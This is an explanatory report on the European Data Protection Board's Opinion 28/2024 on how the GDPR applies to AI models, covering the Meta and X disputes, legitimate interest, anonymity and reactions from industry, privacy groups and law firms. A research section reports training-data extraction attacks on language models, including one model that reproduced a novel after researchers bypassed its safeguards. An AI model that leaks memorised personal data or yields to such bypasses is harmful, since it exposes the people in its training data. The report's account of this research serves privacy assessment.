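# Reactions to the European Data Protection Board's December 2024 opinion on AI models

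## What the opinion said and why it was requested

In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) explained how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to artificial intelligence models trained on information about people. National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR and agree on common guidance through the Board. The Board adopted the opinion on 17 December 2024 and published it the next day. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), the lead regulator for many large US technology companies, had asked for it.

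Under the GDPR, personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, including a signed forum comment as well as a medical file. The organisation that decides why and how to process such data is the controller, and it must have one of the six legal bases listed in Article 6. One is consent. Another is legitimate interest, which allows processing without consent if the controller meets three conditions, set out below. AI developers mostly choose legitimate interest because, as France's data protection authority, the CNIL, explained in *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026), consent is often hard to obtain at large scale or when a developer collects data indirectly. A company that copies millions of web pages has no ready way of asking the people who appear on them.

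### The disputes with Meta and X

The DPC (2025) reports that Meta informed it in March 2024 of a plan to train a large language model on what adults across the EU had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. From 22 May, Meta sent people in Europe more than two billion notifications and emails, each with a link to an objection form. Fratta (2024), of Meta's privacy policy team, publicly defended the plan in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*, calling legitimate interest the most appropriate basis for using public data at the scale that training needs. Fratta added that models without European posts would misunderstand European languages and culture, and that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data.

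The Vienna-based privacy group noyb, led by the activist Max Schrems, disagreed. ABC News reported in *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data* that the group had complained to 11 national authorities and urged them to stop the training before it began. noyb argued that Meta had no interest that outweighed those of its users, that it had never specified what the data was for, and that it should have asked people for consent instead of offering an opt-out. The DPC, on behalf of the other European authorities, asked Meta to wait. On 14 June the DPC (2024) welcomed Meta's decision to pause, while Meta called the delay a step backwards for European innovation.

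By the time the DPC acted against X, the company had been using its European users' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok, since 7 May 2024. Silicon Republic reported in *DPC says X has paused processing EU user data after court order* (2024) that X had included users by default, so anyone who did not want their posts used had to find the setting and turn it off. The DPC applied urgently to the Irish High Court under a power to seek an order suspending data processing. When X agreed on 8 August to suspend its use of the posts, the DPC (2024) noted that no lead authority had ever made such an application.

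Neither episode produced a ruling on the law, because Meta had paused voluntarily and X settled. On 4 September, X made its undertaking permanent and the court struck out the case. The Irish regulator asked the Board for an opinion the same day, as it announced in *Data Protection Commission welcomes conclusion of proceedings relating to X’s AI tool* (2024). It wanted the authorities to agree on the core issues, and it had to deal with pending complaints about several companies' AI training.

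### The request and how the Board handled it

Any authority may ask the Board for an opinion on a matter of general application, under Article 64(2) GDPR. The DPC told the Board that the national authorities had no harmonised position on AI models, and put four questions, which in plain words were these:

1. Does a model trained on personal data always fall outside the definition of personal data? If not, how can anyone show that a given model does?
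2. How should a controller that relies on legitimate interest to develop a model demonstrate that this basis is appropriate?
3. How should it demonstrate the same for using the model after training?
4. If a developer trained a model on unlawfully processed data, what does that mean for the model's later use?

The second question covered both data that companies collect from their own users, as Meta and X did, and data they take from elsewhere, for instance by web scraping (automatically collecting information from public web pages).

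By law, the Board had eight weeks to issue the opinion, counted from 13 September, when its Chair, Anu Talus, and the requesting authority found the file complete. Talus extended the deadline, which the law allows by up to six weeks, because the matter was complex. Without the extension, the Board would have had to finish in early November, within days of a remote event on 5 November at which it heard companies, associations, NGOs, law firms and academics. The EDPB (2024) described its decision to hold the event as exceptional. The Board also consulted the AI Office, the European Commission's office for AI governance. According to the minutes in the EDPB's *99th Plenary meeting* (2025), Talus said at the early December meeting that cooperation with the office on the coming opinion had already begun.

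The members were still changing the text on the day they adopted it. The minutes in the EDPB's *100th Plenary meeting* (2025) show that they welcomed an opening statement on the benefits of AI and added a passage on using personal data to avoid bias and errors in models. They disagreed over how much to write about what people can reasonably expect to happen to their data. Some thought the list of factors was long enough, while others wanted more practical examples. The members also amended the passage on companies that deploy a model they trained unlawfully. Twenty-six EU members voted for the opinion, one voted against and one abstained. The authorities of Iceland and Norway, which take part although their countries are outside the EU, declared themselves in favour.

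The opinion is the collective position of the authorities rather than Talus's own. She presided over the meeting, signed the text "For the European Data Protection Board" and presented it to the public. In the EDPB's press release, she said that AI innovation should happen "ethically, safely, and in a way that benefits everyone", and that the Board wanted to support it by ensuring respect for the GDPR. She still chaired the Board in November 2026, when the Datenschutzkonferenz (2026), the conference of Germany's data protection authorities, received her as a guest.

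### The answers on anonymity and legitimate interest

The DPC asked about anonymity first because the GDPR does not apply to an anonymous model, so its owner needs no legal basis for running the model itself. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous.

The Board's reasoning starts from how neural networks are trained. A network consists of layers of nodes joined by connections with numerical weights, and training adjusts these weights until the network gives the right output most of the time. The finished model usually contains no separate records like those in a database. But information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, and researchers have shown that users can sometimes extract it deliberately or come across it by accident. Some models are clearly not anonymous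 because they are designed to provide personal data, and the Board gives the example of a model tuned on recordings of one person's voice in order to mimic it. Every other model needs its own assessment. An authority should accept that a model is anonymous only if the chance of obtaining personal data about people in the training set is insignificant, whether directly from the model or through its answers to queries.

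The Board said a developer can rely on legitimate interest as its legal basis if it satisfies all three steps of a test and documents that it has done so. Article 6 does not rank its six legal bases, so the developer need not try consent first.

The test begins with the interest, meaning the broader benefit that the controller or a third party hopes to gain. The interest must be lawful, clearly and precisely articulated, and real rather than speculative. The Board wrote that developing a conversational agent to assist users may qualify, as may building a system to detect fraud or improving the detection of threats to an information system. The first example shows only that a company that makes chatbots can pass this first step.

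Next, the processing must be necessary, which means that it serves the purpose and that no less intrusive method would do so just as effectively. If the developer could build the chatbot with a model that involves no personal data, using personal data is unnecessary and the claim fails. If some personal data is needed, the amount must still be proportionate.

The last step is the balancing test, which weighs the controller's interest against the interests, rights and freedoms of the people whose data it uses. For the chatbot, this means weighing the benefits of the service, including any to those people, against their interest in controlling what they wrote and risks such as the model revealing it to strangers. Much depends on whether they could reasonably expect their data to be used this way. Relevant factors include whether they published the data themselves, have any relationship with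 the company, and know that the data is online. A sentence about AI training in a privacy policy does not by itself create that expectation. If people's interests seem to outweigh the company's, the company may try to change the result by adding safeguards beyond those the law already requires.

The same test applies to developing and deploying a model, but the results can differ because the people in the training data and the people who later use the chatbot face different risks. The EDPB worded the condition slightly more strictly in its press release than in the opinion. It said companies may rely on legitimate interest for such services only if they show that the processing is "strictly necessary".

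### Models trained unlawfully

The EDPB first set out what an authority can do about the training itself if a developer had no valid legal basis for it. The authority may fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the deletion of the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. Where partial deletion is impossible, it may order the developer to delete the whole dataset, the model, or both. Any order must be proportionate, and the authority may consider the risks to people, the gravity of the infringement, the volume of data, the technical and financial feasibility of the measure, and whether the developer could correct the problem by retraining. Deleting a model is therefore a last resort, but the possibility is probably the most alarming part of the opinion for a company that has spent heavily on training one. National law can add to this, and the Board pointed to Italy,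 whose data protection code forbids the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

Whether someone may keep using the model depends on who they are and whether it still contains personal data. The Board distinguished three scenarios.

If the same controller trains and deploys a model that retains personal data, the authority must judge from the circumstances whether training and deployment had separate purposes, and how far the unlawful training affects the lawfulness of the later use. An order to delete the data would, in principle, also stop the controller from using it in deployment. If the controller relies on legitimate interest for the deployment, the assessment must take the unlawful training into account, for instance because people may not expect their data to be used this way.

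**When another controller deploys a model that retains personal data**, each company is responsible for its own processing. Before using the model, the deployer should therefore check whether the developer built it lawfully, including where the data came from, whether it originated in a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. How thorough the check must be depends on the risks of the deployment. Under the AI Act, the EU's separate law on artificial intelligence, providers of high-risk systems must declare that they comply with data protection law. Authorities may take that declaration into account, but it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

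If a developer trains a model unlawfully but anonymises it before anyone deploys it, and the later operation really involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that operation and the unlawful training does not affect it. If the deployed model then collects new personal data, for example from users' questions, the GDPR applies to that data, but the unlawful training does not affect whether processing it is lawful.

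This gives developers a strong reason to claim that a model is anonymous, since if the claim succeeds, unlawful training does not make the model's later use unlawful. The Board recognised this risk and wrote that merely asserting anonymity is not enough. Authorities may still impose corrective measures for the unlawful training even if the model is anonymous.

All three answers concern only the lack of a legal basis. The Board did not analyse what happens when a developer has a valid basis but breaks another rule, for example by failing to inform people properly.

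### What the Board left out

The Board itself listed larger omissions. It did not analyse the rules on automated decision-making, data protection impact assessments, data protection by design, or whether a new purpose is compatible with the one for which a company first collected data. Nor did it analyse the rules on special category data, meaning data on matters such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation, which Article 9 GDPR forbids anyone to process unless an exception applies. This last omission matters most for large training sets because, as the Board recalled, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that the prohibition covers a whole dataset if someone collects it in bulk without being able to separate the items and even one of them is sensitive. A developer could therefore pass the three-step test and still be barred by Article 9 from processing the data.

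The opinion also does not clear any company. It is addressed to the national authorities and gives them what the DPC later called "general criteria" for assessing particular cases. The Board did not decide whether Meta's plan or X's training of Grok had been lawful, and controllers remain responsible for proving their own compliance. A report by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, stressed how much discretion this leaves to national authorities. But if an authority does not follow the opinion, another authority concerned or the European Commission may bring the matter back to the Board, which can then issue a binding decision.

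## How industry, privacy groups and lawyers responded

Meta read the opinion as approval, although it cleared no company. A Meta spokesperson quoted in *Europe’s privacy watchdogs tell AI companies what they must do* (Meyer, 2024) welcomed the Board's recognition of legitimate interest as a basis for training generative models. The spokesperson complained that regulators had approved what the industry proposed at the start of the year only after "many months of unnecessary delay", and urged them to apply the principles quickly and pragmatically.

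Meta had some reason to be impatient, because it had held back its European training since June. But the Board never applied the three-step test to Meta's plan, so "approve" is an overstatement. The Board was also only partly responsible for the delay. Nearly three months passed between Meta's pause and the DPC's request, and the Board then answered within the fourteen weeks the law allows.

### Trade associations

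Claudia Canelles Quaroni made the broader case for industry on the same day in CCIA Europe's *EDPB Opinion on AI Data Processing* (2024). Canelles Quaroni is senior policy manager at the trade association, whose members include Meta, X and Google. She called the confirmation of legitimate interest "an important step towards more legal certainty", but objected that the opinion "still leaves a lot of discretion" to national authorities. She argued that developers need good data for their models to give accurate answers, show less bias and reflect the diversity of European society. Without greater legal clarity and a practical framework, she warned, Europeans might miss out on the most advanced products.

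On 20 December, Allied for Startups' *The EDPB Opinion on Data Processing for AI Training* (2024) called the opinion a significant step that might still fall short of startups' expectations. It cited unnamed experts who thought the text lacked practical guidance and could leave businesses as uncertain as before. Its more specific points came from a statement that fifteen trade associations, including Allied for Startups and CCIA Europe, had issued on 4 November, six weeks before the opinion was published.

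In eco's *Joint industry statement on the upcoming EDPB Opinion*, the associations doubted that a "fast-track opinion" was the right instrument for such a complex subject and suggested more extensive guidelines. They also asked the Board to avoid "prescriptive technical steps" and let companies choose how to comply. These requests are in tension, because giving companies more freedom to choose their safeguards makes it harder to tell them in advance which ones will be enough.

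DIGITALEUROPE, which represents 108 large corporations and 41 national trade associations, appears to have issued no statement on the opinion itself. It had set out its position on 20 November in *Legitimate interest* (2024), a response to the Board's separate draft guidelines on legitimate interest as a legal basis. DIGITALEUROPE argued that this is the only suitable basis for models trained on billions of data points, because obtaining individual consent is "technically unfeasible". It asked for templates and more examples of lawful uses, and objected to the idea that a safeguard counts as additional only if it goes beyond what the GDPR requires. It called this idea "illogical" because safeguards are already part of the balancing test.

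Four weeks later the Board repeated that idea in the opinion. The reasoning is that if people's interests outweigh the company's even when the company obeys every other rule, obeying those rules cannot change the result.

### Privacy groups

Tom West, a legal officer at the rights group Privacy International, told Meyer that much of the opinion was "telling AI companies what they should have been doing anyway". On this reading, the Board gave industry little new, because the three-step test and the duty to limit data collection were already law. West added that the opinion showed that being innovative does not excuse a company from the law. West also said that removing one person's information from a trained model is virtually impossible, and supported keeping the deletion of whole models as a possible sanction.

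Other advocates had argued that models such as OpenAI's GPT series could not pass the test because their developers trained them without a specific use in mind. The Board did not adopt that argument, and its example of an acceptable interest, a conversational agent that assists users, is very broad.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups that includes noyb, published a longer criticism, *The EDPB's Rorschach Test*, on 19 February 2025. The title refers to the psychological test in which people describe what they see in an inkblot. EDRi credited noyb's complaints with leading to the DPC's request. It accepted that the Board had reaffirmed the GDPR's principles against industry pressure, but thought the text so ambiguous that "everyone seems to see what they want to see".

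In early reactions, Meta read the opinion as approval. Armangau wrote in the Euronews article *EU data watchdog sets terms for AI model's legitimate use* that nobody may deploy a model built on illegally processed data, but the Board had not imposed a blanket ban.

EDRi also criticised how the Board had prepared the opinion, calling the timetable "expedited" and the involvement of outsiders "limited and asymmetrical". The trade associations had also complained about the speed. The Board allowed one participant per organisation at its remote consultation event in November. The limit was the same for everyone, but a large technology company could have been represented by its own participant and by one from each association it belonged to. The Board called the event public, while MLex's *EU privacy board's opinion on AI models' data processing questioned* (2024) described it as a closed-door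 workshop.

EDRi objected mainly to the opinion's focus on legitimate interest, which it said "weakens the requirement for companies to get explicit consent" and gave them a way to use personal data without permission. This overstates the law, because the GDPR does not rank consent above other legal bases. The objection is more convincing as a prediction of how companies would use the opinion, and Meta's statement supports it. However, the focus came from the DPC, which asked in two of its four questions how a company relying on legitimate interest should justify that choice, and never asked when a company needs consent.

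### Law firms

The lawyers who commented in these weeks work for firms that advise companies. They judged the opinion mainly by whether a client could use it, and none of them spoke for the people whose data is in the training sets. Their firms also stand to earn fees from the case-by-case assessments they complained about.

Eduardo Ustaran, a partner at Hogan Lovells, was the most favourable. He told the IAPP that the opinion was one of the "most consequential" views of the GDPR anywhere, given how much AI development depends on data. He considered it a pragmatic attempt to protect innovation, in line with the views of other regulators such as the UK's Information Commissioner's Office. He thought the approach to legitimate interest was not new, but found the "granular description" of how to assess particular uses of data "very revealing".

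Four lawyers at Bird & Bird found much less detail in the same text. In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues counted 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might". The count slightly exaggerates the problem, because "may" in legal writing often means that someone has a power, as when an authority may impose a fine. The lawyers wrote that companies had hoped to move from theory to practical solutions, and that "we are partway there". They thought France's CNIL had already given more comprehensive guidance on legitimate interest, and suspected the Board might be keeping its text deliberately ambiguous while the technology changes.

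They also named omissions that matter to developers. For example, the Board did not discuss the EU Court of Justice's case law allowing search engines to rely on legitimate interest, though search engines also copy the web in bulk without asking. But they were encouraged that the Board no longer implied that social media posts were off limits, as it had in its earlier report on ChatGPT.

In *Unboxing the EDPB’s Opinion on AI Models* (27 December 2024), Gibson Dunn welcomed the Board's decision not to rule out legitimate interest as a legal basis, even for scraped data, but expected the necessity step to cause problems. Large language models need enormous amounts of text, which in practice means scraping public websites and so collecting personal data. The firm argued that training would be seriously impeded if developers had to prove each time that they could not have trained the model without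 such data. It also asked what privacy notices are for if they do not by themselves shape what people can reasonably expect.

Slaughter and May doubted whether developers could carry out the measures the Board recommended. One of these is an opt-out list, which people could join even before scraping begins by giving details that identify them on particular websites. Gibson Dunn expected such measures to be extremely hard to apply to scraped data, because the developer has no relationship with the people concerned.

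Ustaran and the doubters disagree less than they seem to. Ustaran valued the Board's list of things to consider, while the others wanted to know whether a client who had considered them all would be safe, which they could not tell from the opinion.

### The shared complaint about national discretion

CCIA Europe and EDRi wanted very different things from the Board, but both objected to how much it left to national authorities. Companies fear that they cannot predict the rules, while advocates fear that people will have weaker protection in some countries than in others. CCIA Europe's Canelles Quaroni wanted continuing dialogue with the authorities to reach "proportionate and balanced interpretations". EDRi's policy adviser Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal told Armangau in December 2024 that broad discretion could lead to inconsistent enforcement. She said a lack of alignment had already caused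 problems under the GDPR and threatened people's fundamental rights. She also objected to the opinion's treatment of anonymity.

The Irish Data Protection Commission (2024) described the opinion as a "harmonised position" for all authorities to take into account, and its chairperson, Des Hogan, said it brought "much needed clarity". The authorities had needed that clarity. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority had taken the view that large language models do not store personal data, which is hard to reconcile with the Board's later opinion.

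The opinion narrowed the differences between data protection authorities but did not end them. In *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*, Barczentewicz described how in May 2025 the Irish authority appeared to accept Meta's revised training plan, while Hamburg's sent a letter suggesting it might intervene.

Jambert and De Cicco (2025), of the Board's secretariat, noted in *The EDPB Consistency Opinion 28/2024 on AI models* that the remedy when an authority does not follow the opinion is a binding decision by the Board. This works well against an authority that openly rejects the opinion, for example by treating every language model as anonymous without looking at the evidence. It is much less useful when two authorities weigh the factors listed in the opinion and reach different results, since both can say they followed it.

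### What a company can learn about another firm's model

The problem is clearest for a business that did not train the model it uses. Suppose a small firm in Lisbon builds a customer-service assistant on a language model licensed from a large US developer. If the model retains personal data, the firm should first check how the developer trained it.

It is unclear how much a company deploying a model has to establish about its development. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Data protection and training AI models* (2024) told deployers in its headline that they "must assess whether the models they use were developed lawfully". Jameson and colleagues gave milder advice, that a company should satisfy itself that the model "was not obviously developed unlawfully". Under the milder version, the company looks for warning signs and may go ahead if it finds none. A strict authority could demand positive evidence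 that the training was lawful. The EDPB's opinion supports both readings. It says the check should "ascertain" that the developer did not process data unlawfully, but its examples, such as a data breach or a ruling by an authority or court, are warning signs.

Rulings are the easiest thing for the firm to check, because it can search published decisions. But finding none proves little, since a search in December 2024, for example, would have found no rulings on Meta's or X's training, despite the disputes over both.

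The source of the training data is harder to establish. Meyer described the big developers as "very opaque" about what they train on. OpenAI, for example, said it did not actively seek out personal information and filtered out websites that aggregate large amounts of it. The Lisbon firm can learn something about OpenAI's methods from this statement, but not which sites the company scraped or how it weighed its interests against those of the people whose data was on them. The Board encouraged developers to publish such details, including their balancing tests, as an extra safeguard, but did not require them to.

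The firm also cannot easily avoid the question by showing that the model is anonymous, because the developer holds most of the evidence, such as code reviews and the results of simulated attacks. Meyer noted that the big AI companies tend not to claim that their models are anonymous.

The firm can test its own product by asking the assistant for information about real people, and add filters based on the results. The Board said that technical barriers to disclosure count in the deployer's balancing test, especially those that the developer built in and the deployer cannot circumvent. The firm's tests measure the risk of using the model, but they cannot show whether it was trained lawfully.

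Gibson Dunn advised companies in this position to document their checks, be ready to show them to an authority, and consider contractual protection in case an order against the developer affects their use of the model. The advice is sensible, but a contract can only compensate the company for its losses and does not bind an authority. A small customer may also lack the bargaining power to get such protection.

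The firm can therefore show that it checked, but usually not that the training was lawful. The Board partly allows for this by accepting a lighter check where the risks are lower, and a customer-service assistant with good filters probably qualifies. But the Portuguese authority might accept a search for rulings and a written assurance from the developer, while another country's authority asks a competitor using the same model for a list of sources that the developer will not disclose. The competitor cannot meet that demand, and the same people in the training data get more protection from one authority than from the other, so industry and EDRi are both right on this point.

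### What the Board could have decided

The Board's defenders usually argue that it had to answer general questions and could not decide particular cases. Gibson Dunn, despite its criticisms, largely accepted this. In an opinion under Article 64(2) GDPR, the Board answers the questions an authority asks, whereas it can issue guidelines under Article 70 on its own initiative and choose their scope. The firm thought the Board would have been "unwise" to attempt concrete answers to some of the questions while the technology was changing so fast.

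Jambert and De Cicco also pointed to the short deadline. They noted that consulting the public is difficult before the opinion is issued and impossible afterwards, because the opinion is final.

The defence is a good answer to anyone who expected a verdict on Meta or X. The Board had no investigation file on either company, and other firms would have learned little about their own training from a ruling on one company's. The defence is also a fair answer to EDRi's complaint about speed, although the DPC could have asked for guidelines instead.

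The opinion should have included more practical detail. The Board could have explained what documents a deployer should request from a developer, and what to do if the developer refuses, without judging any company, because these are general questions. The CNIL had written fuller guidance on legitimate interest. With more time and a public consultation, the Board might also have supplied the practical examples that some of its members wanted.

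When the Board published the opinion, it promised more specific guidelines on web scraping. It adopted a draft for consultation, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), on 7 July 2026, almost nineteen months later. Slaughter and May, which had doubted the opinion's feasibility, found practical steps for developers in the draft but said in *Caught in the web* that the bar remained high. According to Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026), the draft applies to organisations that scrape data to train generative AI and to those that acquire scraped datasets from others. The firm in Lisbon belongs to neither group, because it licenses a finished model and never receives the dataset, though Sidley thought the draft was also relevant to companies procuring AI systems.

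## Whether a model trained on personal data can be anonymous

For a model to be anonymous under the EDPB's test, the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, must both be insignificant "for any data subject". The assessment must take into account all the means that the company or another person is reasonably likely to use.

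An authority judges which means of extracting personal data are likely to be used from objective facts, such as a technique's cost, the time it takes, the technology available and what else the person using it knows. It must also consider people who were not meant to have the model. An "insignificant" likelihood of extraction does not mean zero, but the Board gave no figure.

### The evidence an authority would examine

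The authority would look at which data sources the company chose or excluded, whether it removed or disguised personal data before training, and whether its training methods limited what the model retains about individuals. One such method, differential privacy, adds random noise during training so that the finished model comes out almost the same whether or not any one person's data was included. Filters on the model's answers help only with the second half of the test, since they don't prevent direct extraction.

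Code reviews and audits can show that the company built what it planned. The authority would also want results from simulated attacks, including attempts to make the model repeat training text, to reconstruct records, or to work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set (membership inference). Passing these tests shows resistance only to the attacks the company tried.

The company's documentation should ideally list the web addresses of sources, the ratio of training data to parameters, and who tested the model, when and with what results. No single item is decisive. If the authority cannot confirm from the documentation that the measures to make the model anonymous worked, it may find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

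### The same model, published or kept inside a company

Suppose a retailer trains a language model on emails from a million customers. It could publish the model for anyone to download, or keep it on its own server, where ten employees use it to draft replies. The model is identical in both cases, but the Board accepted that an authority might reach different conclusions about whether it is anonymous.

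If the retailer publishes the model, it cannot know how many people might attack the model or what methods they might use, so the authority would expect extensive testing. A filter that blocks phone numbers in the retailer's chat window offers little protection, because anyone who has downloaded the model can run it without the filter. The retailer also cannot recall downloaded copies if someone later develops a better technique.

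If only an organisation's own staff can use a model, say ten employees, the data protection authority can concentrate on what personal data they might obtain by querying it, whether one of them might copy it, and whether an outsider might break in. Access controls are important in this case, and less testing may be enough.

The threshold for anonymity is the same whether a model is published or used only inside a company. For example, a model might supply a customer's phone number whenever someone types her name, because she signed dozens of the training emails with both. An employee could obtain the number by accident, so the model would not be anonymous even inside the company. If only a specialist with direct access to the model could recover the number, the internal model might count as anonymous even though the published one would not.

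Anna's number alone defeats the claim that the model is anonymous, because the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it must be insignificant for every person in the training data. Clyde & Co's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2025) gives the example of a public figure who is easier to identify than everyone else and so compromises the anonymity of the whole model. The retailer cannot easily remove what the model learned from Anna's emails and call the rest anonymous, because that information is spread through weights the model also uses for everything else.

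Anonymity is harder to assess when the training data covers many people. Suppose each customer faces a one-in-a-million chance that someone recovers their data, which looks insignificant for that customer. With a million customers and independent chances, the probability that someone recovers at least one customer's data is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. The Board's wording suggests using the individual figure. But once someone has recovered a customer's data, the retailer can hardly still claim that the model is anonymous.

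### Hamburg's case that language models store no personal data

Five months before the opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that large language models store no personal data. On this view, training must still be lawful, and people keep their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but they cannot ask anyone to correct or delete anything in the model itself.

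The argument begins with how a language model splits text into fragments called tokens. The name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". According to the authority, the model does not hold the name, only the information that "ller" tends to follow "Mü" in certain contexts. The EU Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but unlike a token, each of those points to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. Denmark's authority had taken a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

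This reasoning would also imply, wrongly, that a customer database contains no names, because a computer stores every document as numbers that mean nothing individually. The Hamburg authority (HmbBfDI) anticipated a version of this objection, pointing out that a key restores an encrypted file completely, whereas nothing restores a model's whole training set. That is true, but a single recovered sentence about Mia Müller is enough to affect her. The Board later wrote that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection.

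The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) had disagreed with Hamburg that same July. It described the prompt as the means of identification, so one must ask for each application whether anyone is reasonably likely to use a prompt that identifies someone.

Hamburg's second argument is stronger. The authority doubted that anyone is reasonably likely to make a model reproduce training data, even if it can, because attacks take expertise and time and may be illegal in Germany. The attacker also usually needs the original training data to tell a memorised fact from an invented one. Whether the authority is right depends on the technical evidence.

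An article on LexBlog described the opinion as a rejection of the "Hamburg thesis". But Hamburg's commissioner welcomed it as a step away from debating the legal nature of models and towards regulating the systems built on them, which need safeguards whether or not the model is anonymous (Fuchs, 2025). This reading is generous, because the Board also told authorities to consider direct access to the model, and a system's output filters do not protect against that.

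### Doubts about the threshold

EDRi's Domínguez de Olazábal told Armangau that the Board's distinction "may seem plausible in theory" but was "unrealistic" to apply at the threshold it had set, which would make it hard to protect people effectively. Emily Litka of the privacy law firm Hintze Law wrote in *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment* that documenting anonymity "may be exceedingly difficult and/or cost prohibitive", because researchers are still studying the risks a company must rule out. Hamburg's approach would have avoided that expense and the awkward question of what deleting someone's data from a model would involve.

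Others preferred assessing each model separately to applying a general rule. Gibson Dunn welcomed the Board's refusal to say that models trained on personal data can never be anonymous. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, accepted in *Datenschutzkonformer Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025) that each model needs to be examined individually. It pointed out that many companies, especially smaller ones, use compact or specially adapted models instead of the largest general-purpose ones.

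The best reason for assessing models separately is that their risks vary widely, from a small model that predicts delivery times to a chatbot trained on much of the web. A single rule for both would either exempt the chatbot or burden the delivery model for no benefit.

### What researchers have recovered from models

The Board cited an early study by Carlini and colleagues (2021), *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. The researchers generated 600,000 samples of text with OpenAI's GPT-2 and selected 1,800 that might be memorised. They confirmed that 604 of these came from the training data. Forty-six of the confirmed samples named individuals outside news reports, and 32 contained contact details. Some of the memorised text came from a single document, so even people who rarely appear online can be at risk.

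Two years later, Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 passages of training data from ChatGPT with about $200 worth of queries. The HmbBfDI objected that this figure left out the researchers' expertise and the work of comparing the answers with nine terabytes of text. The objection is fair as applied to the research, but someone looking for a stranger's phone number can check it by calling, without comparing it with that text.

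More recent commercial models also memorise text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four systems released in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3 per cent, without the researchers bypassing any safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 95.8 per cent after they bypassed its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 stopped at 4 per cent.

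Many copies of a famous novel exist online, and repetition makes memorisation more likely, so these percentages do not show how often a model would reproduce a private person's details. They do show that a model can hold far more than its chatbot normally outputs. The wide differences between the systems also support assessing each one separately. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), said when it opened a consultation that language models "can reproduce personal information verbatim" from their training data.

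Recovering a long passage word for word is much better proof that a model was trained on it than a positive membership inference result. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang et al., 2024) argues that such a result is convincing only if one knows how often the test would give the same result for a model that had never seen the data. Finding out would require training a second large model without the data, which is impractical, and outsiders do not know exactly what was in the training set anyway.

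So a person who suspects that a company trained a model on their posts usually cannot prove it with such a test. This matters less when an authority examines a claim that a model is anonymous, because the company has to prove the claim. But the company cannot rely heavily on a negative result either.

On this evidence, a large language model trained on web pages and released to the public would probably fail the Board's test. EDRi's doubts about the threshold are justified for such models. A small model, or one trained with strong differential privacy, has a much better chance of passing.

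### EDPS v SRB and the draft guidelines

On 4 September 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled in EDPS v SRB, a case about comments that the Single Resolution Board, an EU banking agency, had collected and then passed to a consultancy without the commenters' names. The Court confirmed that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another that has no realistic way to identify the people concerned. The agency still had to tell the commenters who the recipients would be, because that duty applied when it collected the comments, which were then personal data in its hands.

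The firm in Lisbon that licenses a model from a US developer could cite the ruling to argue that the model is anonymous from the firm's perspective, even if the developer could extract personal data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted on 7 July, makes this argument difficult. Under the draft, data is also personal for a company that is reasonably likely to pass it to someone able to identify the people in it. A firm whose chatbot answers questions from the public may be passing data to such people.

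The draft updates the 2014 guidance that the opinion relied on. Clyde & Co noted that this guidance does not address AI models. Under the draft, data is anonymous if it contains no unique combination of details relating to one person (No Record Isolation), nobody can link a person's record to another dataset (No Linkage), and nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference from the data (No Inference). Data that fails any of these criteria needs further analysis.

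The inference criterion matters most for AI models, which usually contain no separate records. The Board explains that someone may prompt a model with what they know about a person to learn something new. The model fails the criterion if the result concerns an identifiable person, could affect that person's rights and interests, and depends on the data under assessment instead of general knowledge. The retailer's model would reveal information from Anna's emails if it gave her phone number, but not if it guessed that she likes tea because most customers do.

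According to the draft, a company can check whether an inference depends on a person's records by comparing a version of the model trained with them to one trained without them. If the inference works equally well with both, it comes from the wider population. For a large language model, this requires a second training run, which Zhang and colleagues also identified as an obstacle. The draft also allows a company to trace how the inference arose or, if neither method is possible, to show that it could have come from general knowledge.

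The draft also weakens Hamburg's argument about effort. The EDPB considers that time and cost will not generally prevent people from using known techniques, and expects AI agents to reduce both further. It cautions against assuming that nobody has a motive. A legal ban on a technique normally counts in the company's favour, unless there is enough evidence that people are likely to ignore it. A contractual ban does not count as a legal prohibition.

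The draft partly supports Hamburg's point that memorised facts are hard to tell from invented ones. In one of its examples, a technique correctly infers one employee's salary, but the Board does not treat this as successful identification because the person using the technique can only guess which of the results is right. Invented answers may therefore give people in the training data some protection, as long as nobody can check the answers another way.

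The EDPB closed its consultation on 30 October 2026 and does not appear to have published final guidelines by early December. The text may still change, and the Digital Omnibus could alter the definition of personal data. Once the guidelines are final, authorities will use them to assess whether an AI model is anonymous, because the Board told authorities in its opinion to apply the most recent guidance on anonymisation. A company that assessed a dataset as anonymous under the 2014 guidance would not have to redo its assessment, although the Board recommends checking periodically whether identification has become easier.

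## Whether companies may train on people's data without asking them

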